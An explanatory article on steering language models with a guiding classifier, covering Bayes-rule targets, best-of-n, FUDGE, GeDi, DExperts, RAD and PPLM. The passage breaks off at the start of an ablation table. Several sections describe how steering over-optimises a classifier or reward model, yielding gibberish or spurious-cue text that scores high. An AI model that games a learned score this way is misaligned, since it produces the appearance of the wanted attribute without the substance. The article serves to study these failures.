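# Classifier-guided steering of language models and how the guiding classifier is fooled

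## What it means to steer a language model with a classifier

Classifier-guided steering controls what a language model writes without changing the model itself. A second model, the guiding classifier, scores text for a wanted attribute, such as positive sentiment, formality or freedom from insults, and a sampling procedure uses the scores to make high-scoring text more likely. One of the best-known early forms is PPLM, which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models* and used to steer OpenAI's GPT-2. They warned that without some check the procedure soon yields "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples", meaning text that scores high but makes no sense to a reader.

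### From token probabilities to a target

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, typically 20,000 or more. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The product of all these probabilities is the probability of the whole text x:

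p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Perplexity puts the same quantity on a per-token scale. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each token, so a perplexity of 20 means about as much uncertainty as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. High perplexity is often a sign of disfluent text, while very low perplexity is often a sign of repetition, because another "very" is easy to predict after "very very very".

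Nothing in p(x) separates cheerful texts from gloomy ones. The classifier supplies that part: it reads a text and returns a number between 0 and 1, which the steering procedure treats as p(a | x), the probability that text x has attribute a. Bayes' rule joins the two:

p(x | a) = p(x) · p(a | x) / p(a)

The denominator is the share of texts with the attribute among everything the language model might write. It is the same for every x, so it makes no difference when texts compete with one another, and what remains is

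p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

Most systems add a dial, the steering strength λ, as an exponent on the classifier's term:

target(x) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)^λ

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), for instance, applies an exponent above 1 at every token. To see what the exponent does, suppose a language model could continue a restaurant review in only three ways, and a sentiment classifier has scored each for positivity.

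| Continuation | Classifier score | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The soup was cold and we sent it back." | 0.02 | 70% | 7% | about 0 | about 0 |
| "The soup was good, if a little salty." | 0.60 | 30% | 93% | 99.9% | 6% |
| "superb soup joy superb superb joy" | 0.999 | 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.05% | 94% |

At λ = 0 the classifier has no influence, so the original model is unchanged. At λ = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule. If the score were a true probability, the result would be the distribution produced by sampling from the model and discarding every text without the attribute. At λ = 10 the faintly positive sentence has almost all the probability, which is roughly what a user raising λ wants. At λ = 30 the gibberish becomes the most probable text. Its probability under the language model is 300,000 times lower than that of the salty soup sentence, but the ratio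 of their classifier scores, 0.999 to 0.60, is more than four million when raised to the thirtieth power. As λ grows without limit, only the highest score counts, and p(x) only breaks ties.

Part of the reason for using a strength above 1 comes from image generation. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) found that at strength 1 their classifier gave the wanted class a probability of around 50%, yet the pictures did not look like that class. Raising the strength fixed this but reduced variety. Between strengths 1 and 10, one of their models rose from 0.56 to 0.76 on a measure of fidelity and fell from 0.65 to 0.44 on a measure of diversity. The exponent alone causes some narrowing of this kind, even with a perfect classifier.

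The usual measure of how far steering has moved a model is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of the steered distribution q from the original p:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) )

It is zero when the two distributions agree and large when the steered model often writes things that the original would almost never write. In the soup example, with natural logarithms, it is 0.9 at λ = 1, 1.2 at λ = 10 and 12.8 at λ = 30. Nearly all of the last increase comes from the gibberish.

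### Attribute, label and score

The symbol p(a | x) conflates three things that can differ. The attribute is the property people want in the text. The label is what annotators, following instructions, wrote down for each training example. The score is the output of a classifier that learned to predict the labels, and steering uses only this score.

Perspective API is the best-documented case of all three diverging. It is a free toxicity-scoring service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, and researchers have used it since 2017 to filter language models' training data and grade their output. It closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective API's *How it Works* publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave the discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann,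 Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the annotation scheme let annotators apply the label when either part of the definition held, so the label covers more comments than the attribute does.

The score then differs from both. Jigsaw normalised it against a collection in which half the texts were toxic, and Hartmann and colleagues stress that it does not correspond to severity, prevalence or the share of annotators who agree. If a score of 0.9 were exactly the right probability for that collection, then by Bayes' rule, the same evidence would give a probability of about 32% in a forum where 5% of comments are toxic.

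Labels also depend on who gives them. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) reports a hostile comment about women that Perspective scored at 0.43. No rater in the control pool called it toxic, but every rater in a pool of LGBTQ annotators did, so reading 0.43 as "mildly toxic" would misdescribe both groups' judgements.

In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the instrument that produces it. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) applies this principle to hate-speech classifiers. A score that sorts newspaper comments well may still be a poor target for steering, because a language model steered by the score can stop producing text that resembles those comments.

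### Three kinds of scoring model

A discriminative classifier learns p(a | x) directly. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design, in which a neural network turns the text into a vector, a final layer turns the vector into one number per label, and the softmax function rescales those numbers into probabilities that sum to one. The classifier never estimates how likely the text itself is.

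A generative classifier estimates how probable a text is under each label and chooses the label that makes it most probable. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) build one by placing a special token for the label at the start of every training text. To classify a new text, they run the model once per label. They argue that a model which must account for every word cannot stop learning at one convenient cue. However, *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) notes that generative classifiers are not automatically resistant to such cues.

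A reward model learns from pairs of texts which one a person prefers, and gives any single response one number, r(x). Developers mostly use it to fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning, maximising the average reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the distribution which solves this problem has a familiar shape:

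target(x) ∝ p(x) · exp( r(x) / β )

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof, which rewrites the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and this target. The objective is therefore largest when the two coincide. If the reward is the logarithm of a classifier's score, r(x) = log p(a | x), the exponential becomes p(a | x) raised to the power 1/β, and the target becomes the steering formula with λ = 1/β. Dropping the KL penalty corresponds to letting λ grow without limit, and Korbak and colleagues show that the best solution then puts all its probability on the text or texts with the highest reward.

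Much of the recent evidence about scores that are optimised too far comes from reward models because of this shared form. Such evidence can show how a learned score behaves under optimisation, but not which cues a sentiment or toxicity classifier relies on, or at what λ that classifier's score stops being informative. Preferences are also less clearly defined than attributes. In two well-known preference datasets that Korbak and colleagues cite, annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

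### How a high score goes wrong

The gibberish about soup is an example of the first failure, unreadable text with a high score. It is off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the classifier learned from, so its score is untested. The problem is real even though an example with three candidates looks contrived. A real language model has an astronomical number of possible outputs, and a strong enough push can land on any bad string among them that the classifier happens to rate highly.

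Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, showed a closely related failure in current models. In their system, a short vector of numbers, the concept code, tells the generator which combination of attributes to write, such as the sentiment and tense of a review. They searched for the code that best satisfied the attached classifiers, with no other term in the objective. The search found codes that scored well, but the resulting text fell into repetition loops or drifted off topic. A language model acting as judge rated none of 20 samples a fluent review, and separate classifiers found the intended attributes at about the rate of chance. The codes were three to seven times farther from the training codes than codes that worked. When Bing and Shao added a penalty for distance from the training codes, perplexity fell from about 130 to about 20 and accuracy rose above chance. The experiment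 shows that optimizing only for a classifier's score can ruin the output, but it does not show how a text classifier would score gibberish, because these classifiers scored codes rather than text.

The second failure can occur in ordinary text, when the classifier relies on a spurious feature, a cue that goes with the label in the training data but does not make the label true. Li, Kumar and Pathak give the example of celebrity portraits that include very few blond men, from which image classifiers learn to use a person's gender as evidence of hair colour. A sentiment classifier could make a similar mistake if its training reviews came from a restaurant popular for celebrations, where happy customers often wrote the word "anniversary". Steering could then produce this: "We came for our anniversary and waited an hour for cold soup." This is a complaint, but it is fluent, has ordinary perplexity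 and gets a high score from the classifier.

The language model's own term, p(x), penalizes gibberish because gibberish is improbable. It offers little protection against the anniversary sentence, which a person might well write. Lowering λ weakens the pull towards the word, but the classifier still scores text containing it higher for the wrong reason.

### Why people steer with a classifier

In 2019 the alternative was mostly to retrain the language model, which was expensive. The sentiment controller of Dathathri and colleagues had about a thousand trainable parameters, while the GPT-2 model it steered had 345 million. They contrasted their method with CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that learned its 50-odd control codes during training and could not easily learn new ones afterward. A separate classifier also lets a user combine attributes and set the strength of each while the model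 runs.

Language models have since learned to follow instructions, so the obvious alternative to steering with a classifier is prompting. A prompt needs no second model. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) notes that GeDi needs a separately trained one and extra computation at each step. But prompts don't control well how strongly the output shows an attribute. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) reports that adjusting token probabilities directly gave stronger and better-calibrated control than writing a number on a scale into the prompt, though its method uses no classifier.

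*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey, lists language models guided by a reward model, code generators guided by a program-analysis tool, and image-describing models that reduce invented details by measuring how well the text matches the picture. *ECO Decoding* (2025) addresses the balance between control and fluency in dialogue, and *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) draws on the same family of methods as classifier-guided steering to rewrite headlines.

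*C3TG* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most ambitious recent example, a story-writing system that covers 17 subcategories of emotion, style, tone and topic. A user can request, for example, joy at 0.9 and humour at 0.85. Several versions of the Llama 2 language model, each fine-tuned for one attribute, jointly produce a draft. Small classifiers score the draft, and another copy of Llama 2 turns the gaps between scores and targets into rewriting instructions. The scores therefore influence the text through a prompt instead of being multiplied with the language model's probabilities. The targets also treat a score as an amount, although a 90% probability that a text is joyful doesn't measure how joyful it is.

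Plain prompting nearly matched C3TG in C3TG's own comparison. On a set of everyday stories, C3TG reached 90.39% attribute accuracy and prompting alone 89.45%, while PPLM, which was designed for simpler tasks and adapted to this one, reached 32.39%. Human raters scored C3TG and prompting almost equally on attribute alignment (4.74 and 4.73 out of 5). The gap between the two was wider on a second, more varied set of stories (85.56% against 80.02%) and in a test of rewriting abusive posts, where the toxicity score was 0.12 with C3TG and 0.29 with prompting. C3TG's rewriting loop is designed to improve classifier scores, so a one-point lead in classifier accuracy is weak evidence that its stories are better.

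## Steering by selecting samples and reweighting words

The target p(x) · p(a | x)^λ gives a weight to every text a language model could write, but no program can list all those texts and draw one in proportion to its weight. Practical methods therefore sample from the target indirectly, and most do so only approximately. Many need only the guiding classifier's score, which they use either to choose among several finished texts or to change the next-word probabilities as the model writes.

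### Choosing among finished texts

Rejection sampling reproduces the target distribution exactly. The program draws a complete text x from the language model, scores it with the classifier, and keeps it with probability p(a | x)^λ. Otherwise it discards the text and draws again. At λ = 1, a text with a score of 0.6 is kept 60% of the time.

This can take a long time. In the soup example, the program needs about 5 draws per accepted text at λ = 1, about 550 at λ = 10 and nearly a million at λ = 30, where it rejects almost every readable sentence. Rare attributes need many draws even at λ = 1. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) gave GPT-2 the first lines of 154 Shakespeare couplets and checked whether the second line it generated was in iambic pentameter, rhymed and ended a sentence. The unsteered model's output never met all three conditions, so rejection sampling could have run for a very long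 time without accepting anything.

Best-of-n draws a number of texts fixed in advance, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so they need not be true probabilities, and a text at 0.999 is chosen over one at 0.998 just as it would be over one at 0.2. The number of draws, n, replaces λ as the measure of steering strength.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution of the result. Let F(x) be the probability that a fresh draw scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two texts tie, best-of-n returns x with probability

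pₙ(x) = F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws beats x. Subtracting the second removes the cases in which x itself never came up. F(x) and F⁻(x) differ by exactly p(x), and the nth powers of two numbers between 0 and 1 differ by at most n times the difference between the numbers. Therefore

pₙ(x) ≤ n · p(x)

The same bound follows without algebra, because best-of-n can only return a text it has drawn, and the chance of drawing x at least once in n attempts is at most n · p(x).

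This argument doesn't depend on the classifier, so the bound holds even when the classifier is completely fooled. The gibberish about soup had a probability of one in a million. Best-of-10 returns it about once in 100,000 runs, and returns the salty soup sentence 97% of the time. Best-of-1000 returns the gibberish in only 0.1% of runs, and raising that to 50% would take roughly 700,000 draws. The target at λ = 30 gave the gibberish a probability of 94%.

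Best-of-n also keeps the whole distribution fairly close to the original. Beirami and colleagues prove that its KL divergence from the language model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that earlier papers had treated as the exact value. At n = 10 the formula gives 1.40, while the actual divergence in the soup example is 1.05. The gap can grow without limit if a model has only two equally likely outputs, because the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula keeps increasing with n.

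The n-fold bound protects against rare texts, but texts that fool a classifier are not always rare. The bound also applies to the combined probability of any group of texts. Suppose 1% of a model's restaurant reviews are complaints that mention an anniversary, and the classifier scores these above everything else. Then best-of-100 returns one of these complaints in 63% of runs, which is how often at least one appears among the 100 samples. This is how best-of-n over-optimizes. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which its shortfall from the best achievable quality grows at least as fast as √n times the reward model's error.

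### Reweighting the next word

Selection cannot help if none of the drafts is any good. Steering each word avoids this, because the score starts to influence the text from the beginning. Write h for the text so far, w for a possible next token and hw for the text with w added. Bayes' rule then gives

p(w | h, a) ∝ p(w | h) · p(a | hw)

The language model supplies p(w | h). The other factor is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, given that it begins with hw. Yang and Klein built FUDGE, short for Future Discriminators for Generation, on this equation. To train the classifier, they took every prefix of each labelled text and gave it the label of the whole text. A positive review that begins "The soup was" contributes "The", "The soup" and "The soup was" as positive examples.

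At each step, FUDGE takes the language model's 200 most probable tokens and appends each one to a separate copy of the text. The classifier scores the 200 extended texts. FUDGE then multiplies each score by the token's original probability, rescales the products to sum to one and draws a token from the resulting distribution.

Here is one such step with made-up numbers. The text so far is "The soup was", and for simplicity the language model has only four possible continuations.

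| Next word | Original probability | Score | Product | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 50% | 0.10 | 0.0500 | 12.8% | about 0 | about 0 |
| good | 30% | 0.80 | 0.2400 | 61.5% | 93.4% | 63.4% |
| served | 19.9% | 0.50 | 0.0995 | 25.5% | 5.9% | about 0 |
| joy | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.00095 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 36.6% |

The products add up to 0.39. If the scores are right, this is the probability that the review will turn out positive, before the next word is known. Dividing each product by 0.39 gives the λ = 1 column. "Cold" correctly keeps a 13% chance, because a few reviews that start this way do end well. The other two columns use a higher λ, but FUDGE uses λ = 1. Yang and Klein note that changing the strength would be trivial, but they keep it fixed because the result would otherwise no longer follow from Bayes' rule.

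Training on fragments lets the method account for words still to come. In one couplet, the second line had to end on its tenth syllable with a rhyme for "fear". After seven syllables, "clear" would have rhymed but come too early, so the system wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth. FUDGE completed 44% of the couplets correctly, against 21% for a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the task. (Shakespeare's couplets scored only 45%, mostly because the automatic checker rejects loose rhymes and archaic pronunciations.) Meter, rhyme and sentence ending each had a separate classifier, and the program multiplied their scores, which is valid only if the three properties are roughly independent.

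### Other ways to score a candidate word

FUDGE runs its classifier on 200 extended texts for every word it writes. Scoring the whole vocabulary would take 20,000 or more. GeDi gets scores for every token from just two runs of a model. Krause and colleagues fine-tune a language model to write under either of two labels, one for the wanted attribute and one for its opposite. Let P⁺ and P⁻ be the probabilities it assigns under each label. With equal priors, and leaving out a learned scaling factor, the score is

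s(hw) = P⁺(hw)^(1/t) / [ P⁺(hw)^(1/t) + P⁻(hw)^(1/t) ]

where t is the number of tokens in hw. The steered probability is then proportional to p(w | h) · s(hw)^λ. One run per label covers every possible next token. Guiding the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 this way took 0.095 seconds per token, against 0.060 for the model alone and 3.1 for PPLM.

Comparing the labels also removes much of what their training data share. A model fine-tuned on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under both labels, so the ratio does little to raise the word's probability. Krause and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model tended to turn any prompt into a film review when it wrote text directly. When they used the same model only to guide GPT-2, it controlled sentiment on other subjects too.

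The exponent 1/t averages the evidence over the length of the text. Without it, a long run of mildly positive words would push the score so close to 1 that the next word would hardly matter. But averaging also weakens the effect of each new word as the text gets longer. A word that is four times as likely under the positive label scores 0.80 as the first token but only 0.53 as the tenth, after nine neutral ones.

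DExperts uses two separate fine-tuned models, an "expert" for the wanted attribute and an "anti-expert" for the unwanted one. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, work with logits, the raw numbers that a language model computes for each token before the softmax turns them into probabilities. They add the difference between the two models' logits, multiplied by λ, to the logits of the model they want to steer. In terms of probabilities this comes to

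steered(w | h) ∝ p(w | h) · [ p⁺(w | h) / p⁻(w | h) ]^λ

Liu and colleagues set λ to 2.0 for toxicity and 3.2 for sentiment. The product of the bracketed ratios over a whole text is P⁺(x) / P⁻(x). By Bayes' rule with equal priors, this equals the odds that a generative classifier would give for the attribute. DExperts therefore uses odds where FUDGE and GeDi use a probability. Odds have no upper limit, so a rare word can gain a lot of probability. Suppose "joy" is 40 times as likely under the expert as under the anti-expert, "good" three times as likely, "served" equally likely and "cold" a quarter as likely. At λ = 2, the probability of "joy" rises from 0.1% to about 35%. Language models estimate the probabilities of very rare words poorly, so a ratio like 40 may be mostly noise.

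CAIF, short for classifier-guided sampling, accepts any existing text classifier. Sitdikov, Balagansky and colleagues (2022), in *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation*, give a practical reason: a search of the model-sharing site Hugging Face turned up about 10,000 text classifiers but only 23 language models conditioned on a topic. The formula is the familiar

steered(w | h) ∝ p(w | h) · p(a | hw)^λ

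and the saving comes from applying it to at most 100 top candidates. It can also skip steps. Sitdikov and colleagues call the classifier only where the entropy of the next-token distribution is high, that is, where the language model leaves several words open. Steering about half of the steps in this way reduced toxicity almost as well as steering all of them.

For toxicity, they compared multiplying a word's weight by (1 − toxicity)^λ with multiplying it by (1 / toxicity)^λ, where toxicity is a classifier's score. Both rules favour cleaner text, but the second still responds strongly to small changes in the score when the text is already clean. With λ = 5, a drop in the score from 0.02 to 0.01 multiplies a word's weight by 1.05 under the first rule and by 32 under the second. In their test on 1,000 prompts, the second rule produced less toxic text with lower perplexity. However, it also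 lets a difference between two harmless words that no reader would notice determine which one appears.

Reward-Augmented Decoding, or RAD, replaces the probability with a reward r(hw) between 0 and 1:

steered(w | h) ∝ p(w | h) · exp( λ · r(hw) )

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) trains a small GPT-2 to predict the whole text's label from every fragment, weighting errors by position so that a mistake at the tenth token counts ten times as much as one at the first. The reward represents a single attribute, toxicity or sentiment, rather than general preference. Because the reward enters through an exponential, a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 has the same effect as a rise from 0.01 to 0.02, multiplying a word's weight by 2.7 at λ = 100. Under FUDGE, the rise from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the weight, while the rise from 0.98 to 0.99 increases it by about 1%.

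RAD's reward model processes text in one direction only and stores its earlier computations, so it processes just one new token for each candidate instead of reprocessing the whole text. Deng and Raffel estimate that with 20 candidates, RAD multiplies the computation needed to run GPT-2 Large by 3.4 but adds only 3% for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. But RAD reduced toxicity less effectively on LLaMA. They suspect this is because LLaMA splits text into tokens differently from GPT-2, which could distort the reward model's scores.

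### Judging a text before it is finished

Steering each word toward a positive review requires a classifier that predicts whether an unfinished review will turn out positive. A classifier trained only on complete reviews may do this badly. It may well give the fragment "I expected to hate this place" a low score, although reviews that begin like this often go on to praise the place. A method that relies on that score will steer the model away from a good opening.

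FUDGE and RAD deal with this by training on fragments. CAIF doesn't, since its whole appeal is that the classifier comes ready-made. The same shortcut is common with reward models, and Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, show what can go wrong. Reward models usually learn by the Bradley–Terry method, which treats the probability that people prefer one response to another as a function of the difference between their rewards:

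P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If training covers only complete responses, fragments never enter the formula. Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model can therefore fit the training data perfectly and still give fragments any values whatever. In their extreme example, the reward is zero until the last token, where the full value appears. A language model "guided" by this reward would write everything except its last token as if there were no guidance at all.

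Trained networks usually behave better than the worst case the theorem allows. In experiments by Rashid and colleagues, ARGS, which scores fragments with a reward model trained on complete responses, still raised the average reward of GPT-2's summaries of Reddit posts from −0.11 to 1.57, so the scores on fragments did carry information. When they trained the reward model on fragments as well, the average rose to 2.36, and GPT-4 preferred the new summaries to those of ARGS in 73% of comparisons. The gain was much smaller on a dialogue task, from −0.97 to −0.88, and can't be distinguished from noise because each figure has a standard error of 0.19. Best-of-10, which scores only finished responses, reached 0.17 on the same task.

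Training on fragments also relies on an assumption, because Rashid and colleagues give each fragment the label of the full response it came from. The opening of a preferred answer therefore counts as better than the opening of a rejected one, even if the rejected answer only went wrong in its last sentence. With enough data, these labeling errors average out, and the reward reflects how likely a fragment is to lead to a preferred response. But that likelihood is based on how the writers in the training data would continue the fragment, and the language model may continue it differently. Controlled decoding, another method in their comparison, learns from the language model's own continuations, but a developer must retrain the scorer for every new language model.

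To score a fragment exactly, a program would have to add up the scores of all its possible continuations, weighted by their probabilities, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Blockwise best-of-n is a compromise that chooses among candidate blocks of text as it goes along. Beirami and colleagues report that it generally reaches about the same balance of reward and KL divergence as ordinary best-of-n with an n ten times smaller. It still has to score unfinished text at the end of each block.

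### Keeping to the model's own candidates

In the worked step, λ = 30 gave "joy" a 37% chance. If the program had considered only the language model's three most probable words, "joy" would have had no chance at any λ. Restrictions like this are standard in text generation. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 90%. The size of this set varies with the context. After "San", the nucleus may hold only "Francisco" and "Diego", while top-k sampling with k = 20 would also keep words that make no sense.

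The effect of removing candidate words depends on when they are removed and which model's probabilities are used. DExperts restricts the choice to the original model's nucleus before it adjusts the logits using the expert and anti-expert, so a word outside the nucleus cannot return, however high its expert logit. GeDi has an extra filter that removes words with low classifier scores. This strengthens the attribute but does not keep out improbable words with high classifier scores.

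In Deng and Raffel's experiments, considering more candidates at each step raised perplexity but didn't always improve control. When they steered GPT-2 Large away from toxicity at λ = 10, perplexity was 12.5 with 20 candidates and 16.9 with 50. At λ = 300, it was 20.0 and 32.8, but the average maximum toxicity was 0.099 in both cases, so the extra candidates made the text less predictable without making it less toxic. More candidates did help steer negative prompts towards positive endings, because cheerful words are often missing from the top 20 after a gloomy prompt. At λ = 60, the success rate rose from 53% with 20 candidates to 64% with 50, while perplexity rose from 25 to 39.

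The rule for choosing candidate words can also distort comparisons between methods. When Sitdikov and colleagues ran DExperts with a top-20 limit instead of nucleus sampling, its perplexity fell from 32.4 to 20.2, below the 25.5 of unsteered GPT-2 with nucleus sampling.

A limit on candidates restricts each word to those the language model ranks highly given the words before it, but it doesn't ensure that the whole text reads well. Twenty candidates at each of 20 steps still allow about 10²⁶ different texts, and some of them read badly even though each word was a reasonable choice when it was picked. Once steering has produced "superb, superb", a third "superb" may well be among the language model's own top candidates.

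### How small shifts add up

With a perfect fragment classifier and λ = 1, the amount by which steering can raise a text's probability is limited. Each step multiplies the probability of the chosen word by p(a | hw) / p(a | h). Over a whole text, the numerator of each step cancels the denominator of the next, leaving p(a | x) / p(a). Starting from "The soup was", where the chance of a positive review was 0.39, no continuation can become more than 1 / 0.39, or 2.6, times as probable as before. If an early word raises the score, later words have less room to raise it further. With λ above 1, the limit is 1 / 0.39 raised to the power λ, which is about 12,000 at λ = 10.

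The cancellation happens only if the score of a fragment equals the average score of its possible continuations, weighted by the language model's probabilities. A classifier that just rewards cheerful words breaks this rule, because it rewards the tenth "superb" as much as the first. If each word in a 100-word text then becomes just 10% more probable, the whole text becomes about 14,000 times as probable. Best-of-n would need at least 14,000 draws to raise any text's probability that much.

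KL divergence makes the contrast more general, since the divergence of a text is the sum of the average divergences at each step. A modest shift of 0.1 per token adds up to 10 over 100 tokens. By the formula of Beirami and colleagues, best-of-n needs about 60,000 draws to reach that divergence. For an idealised language model whose tokens are independent, *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-n comes to match the best possible policy under a KL limit when n grows exponentially with the length of the text. Word-by-word steering reaches the same divergence with computation that grows only in proportion to length. This is why it can produce attributes that selection would practically never find, and also why it can so easily produce bad text.

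Yang and Klein's simplest baseline added a fixed bonus to the logit of every word on a topic list at every step, regardless of what the text already contained. A bonus of 4 makes a word about 55 times as likely relative to words without the bonus, so a word with a probability of 0.01% rises to 0.5%. A bonus of 8 raises it to 23%, and the list had many words. In a test on fantasy writing, raising the bonus from 4 to 8 more than tripled the measure of topic words. Distinct words fell from 33% to 4% of all words written, and perplexity dropped from 35 to 15 because the text had become repetitive.

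## Steering by following the classifier's gradient

Best-of-n, FUDGE and RAD run the guiding classifier on candidate texts and compare the scores. But a classifier is a neural network, so developers can use the same calculus that they use to train it to work out how to change its input to raise the score. Methods based on this idea compute a direction that raises the score and move the text that way, instead of trying candidates one by one. This lets them quickly find both high scores and the classifier's mistakes.

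### What a gradient of the text is

A network can't do arithmetic on words, so it first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers from a lookup table. GPT-2 Large uses 1,280 numbers per token. Every later operation is smooth, so a tiny change to one of these numbers produces a tiny, predictable change in the score. The gradient lists the rate at which the score changes with each number. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much computation as the score itself. Steering keeps the network's weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the text, whereas training does the reverse.

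A text of 20 tokens has 20 × 1,280 = 25,600 numbers to adjust. Suppose, for simplicity, that a small nudge to any one of them changes the score by one unit. Nudging every number in its favourable direction then changes the score by 25,600 units. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by √25,600 = 160 units, as often down as up. So one gradient step moves the score 160 times as far as a typical random step of the same size.

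Best-of-n sampling is also slow because it rarely draws texts to which the language model assigns a low probability p(x). This protects the user from texts such as the gibberish about soup. The gradient of the classifier's score doesn't include p(x), so following it leads towards higher scores whether they come from better text or from an error in the classifier. The methods below take between 3 and 250 gradient steps.

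Following the classifier's gradient is difficult because text is discrete. An embedding can move a thousandth of the way from "good" to "superb", but no word exists at that point. Every gradient method therefore has to change something continuous instead of the words, then turn the result back into real words.

### PPLM: shifting the stored states

PPLM changes the language model's internal state. For every token already in the text, each layer of a transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, which later tokens use to look up information about it. Earlier text affects the next word only through these stored vectors and the latest token. Changing the vectors therefore changes everything the model writes afterwards, without changing its weights. Dathathri and colleagues describe the changes as "gradual reinterpretations of the past".

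For each new word, PPLM first runs the language model and the classifier on the text so far. It then computes the gradient g of log p(a | x) with respect to a change ΔH in the stored vectors, and takes a step in that direction:

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖

The step size α sets the steering strength. PPLM repeats the step 3 to 10 times, runs the language model again with the shifted vectors, and draws the next word from the new probabilities. Because the formula divides by the gradient's length ‖g‖, each step is equally long however flat the score has become. A score that is already close to 1 does nothing to shorten the steps. (This is the form for sentiment. For topics, PPLM scales the steps differently, so that they shrink when a topic word would fit badly.)

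The classifier also has to judge the next word, which hasn't been chosen yet. Drawing a word at random would block the gradient, because a random draw has no derivative. Dathathri and colleagues instead feed in the average of all the word embeddings, weighted by each word's probability of coming next, and acknowledge that this gives a biased estimate. Part of the classifier's input is then a blend of words that could never appear in a text. These blended inputs became a central problem for the methods of 2026.

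PPLM can also steer towards a topic without a trained classifier, using as its score the logarithm of the total probability that the language model assigns to a list of topic words. Shifting the stored vectors also makes related words more likely, unlike adding a fixed bonus to the listed words. In one sample steered towards science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first word from the list, "laws".

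#### The two safeguards

Unchecked gradient steps lead to text that has very low probability under the language model, which is why Dathathri and colleagues warned of fooling examples. They added two safeguards that both use the unmodified language model.

The first is a penalty on the KL divergence between the shifted and the original next-word distributions, with a small weight of 0.01. A KL weight of β corresponds to λ = 1/β in the steering formula, so a weight of 0.01 would give a λ of roughly 100 if PPLM kept taking steps until it converged. But PPLM stops after a few short steps, which probably restrains it at least as much as the penalty does.

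The other safeguard, geometric-mean fusion, acts when PPLM draws the word. If p̃ is the shifted distribution and p the original, PPLM draws from

steered(w | h) ∝ p̃(w | h)^γ · p(w | h)^(1−γ)

with γ between 0.8 and 0.95. The right-hand side equals p · (p̃/p)^γ, which has the same form as the DExperts formula but with an exponent below 1. Fusion is therefore a mild brake. If the shift makes a word a thousand times as likely, the word is still about 250 times as likely after fusion at γ = 0.8, and about 700 times at γ = 0.95, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

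These safeguards can fail when the step size is too large, as a series of texts beginning "The potato" shows. Dathathri and colleagues steered the texts towards science and changed only the step size, α. Up to α = 0.04, the samples were readable and increasingly scientific. At 0.05, the text became "experiment experiment experiment", repeating a word from the science list. The exact threshold means little, because they show only one sample per setting and other potato texts had already collapsed at 0.03. Once the text contains a few repetitions, the unmodified GPT-2 also predicts another one, so a safeguard based on its probabilities no longer prevents the repetition. In their examples, stopping the updates after the first 20 words prevented the collapse.

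The classifier's training data may also have affected the output. When PPLM steered a continuation of "The food is awful" towards positive sentiment at two to three times the usual strength, the text moved from food to praise for a rock musical as a masterpiece. The sentiment classifier had been trained on film reviews. One sample can't show that this was the cause, but such a classifier would score praise for a show highly.

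#### What the ablation measures

Dathathri and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. They compared plain GPT-2, GPT-2 with the classifier choosing the best of ten samples, GPT-2 with gradient steps and a single sample, and GPT-2 with gradient steps and the classifier choosing the best of ten. The program discarded very repetitive samples before choosing. Annotators judged whether each text had the wanted attribute and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

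| Version | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) | Perplexity (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 | 42.1 |
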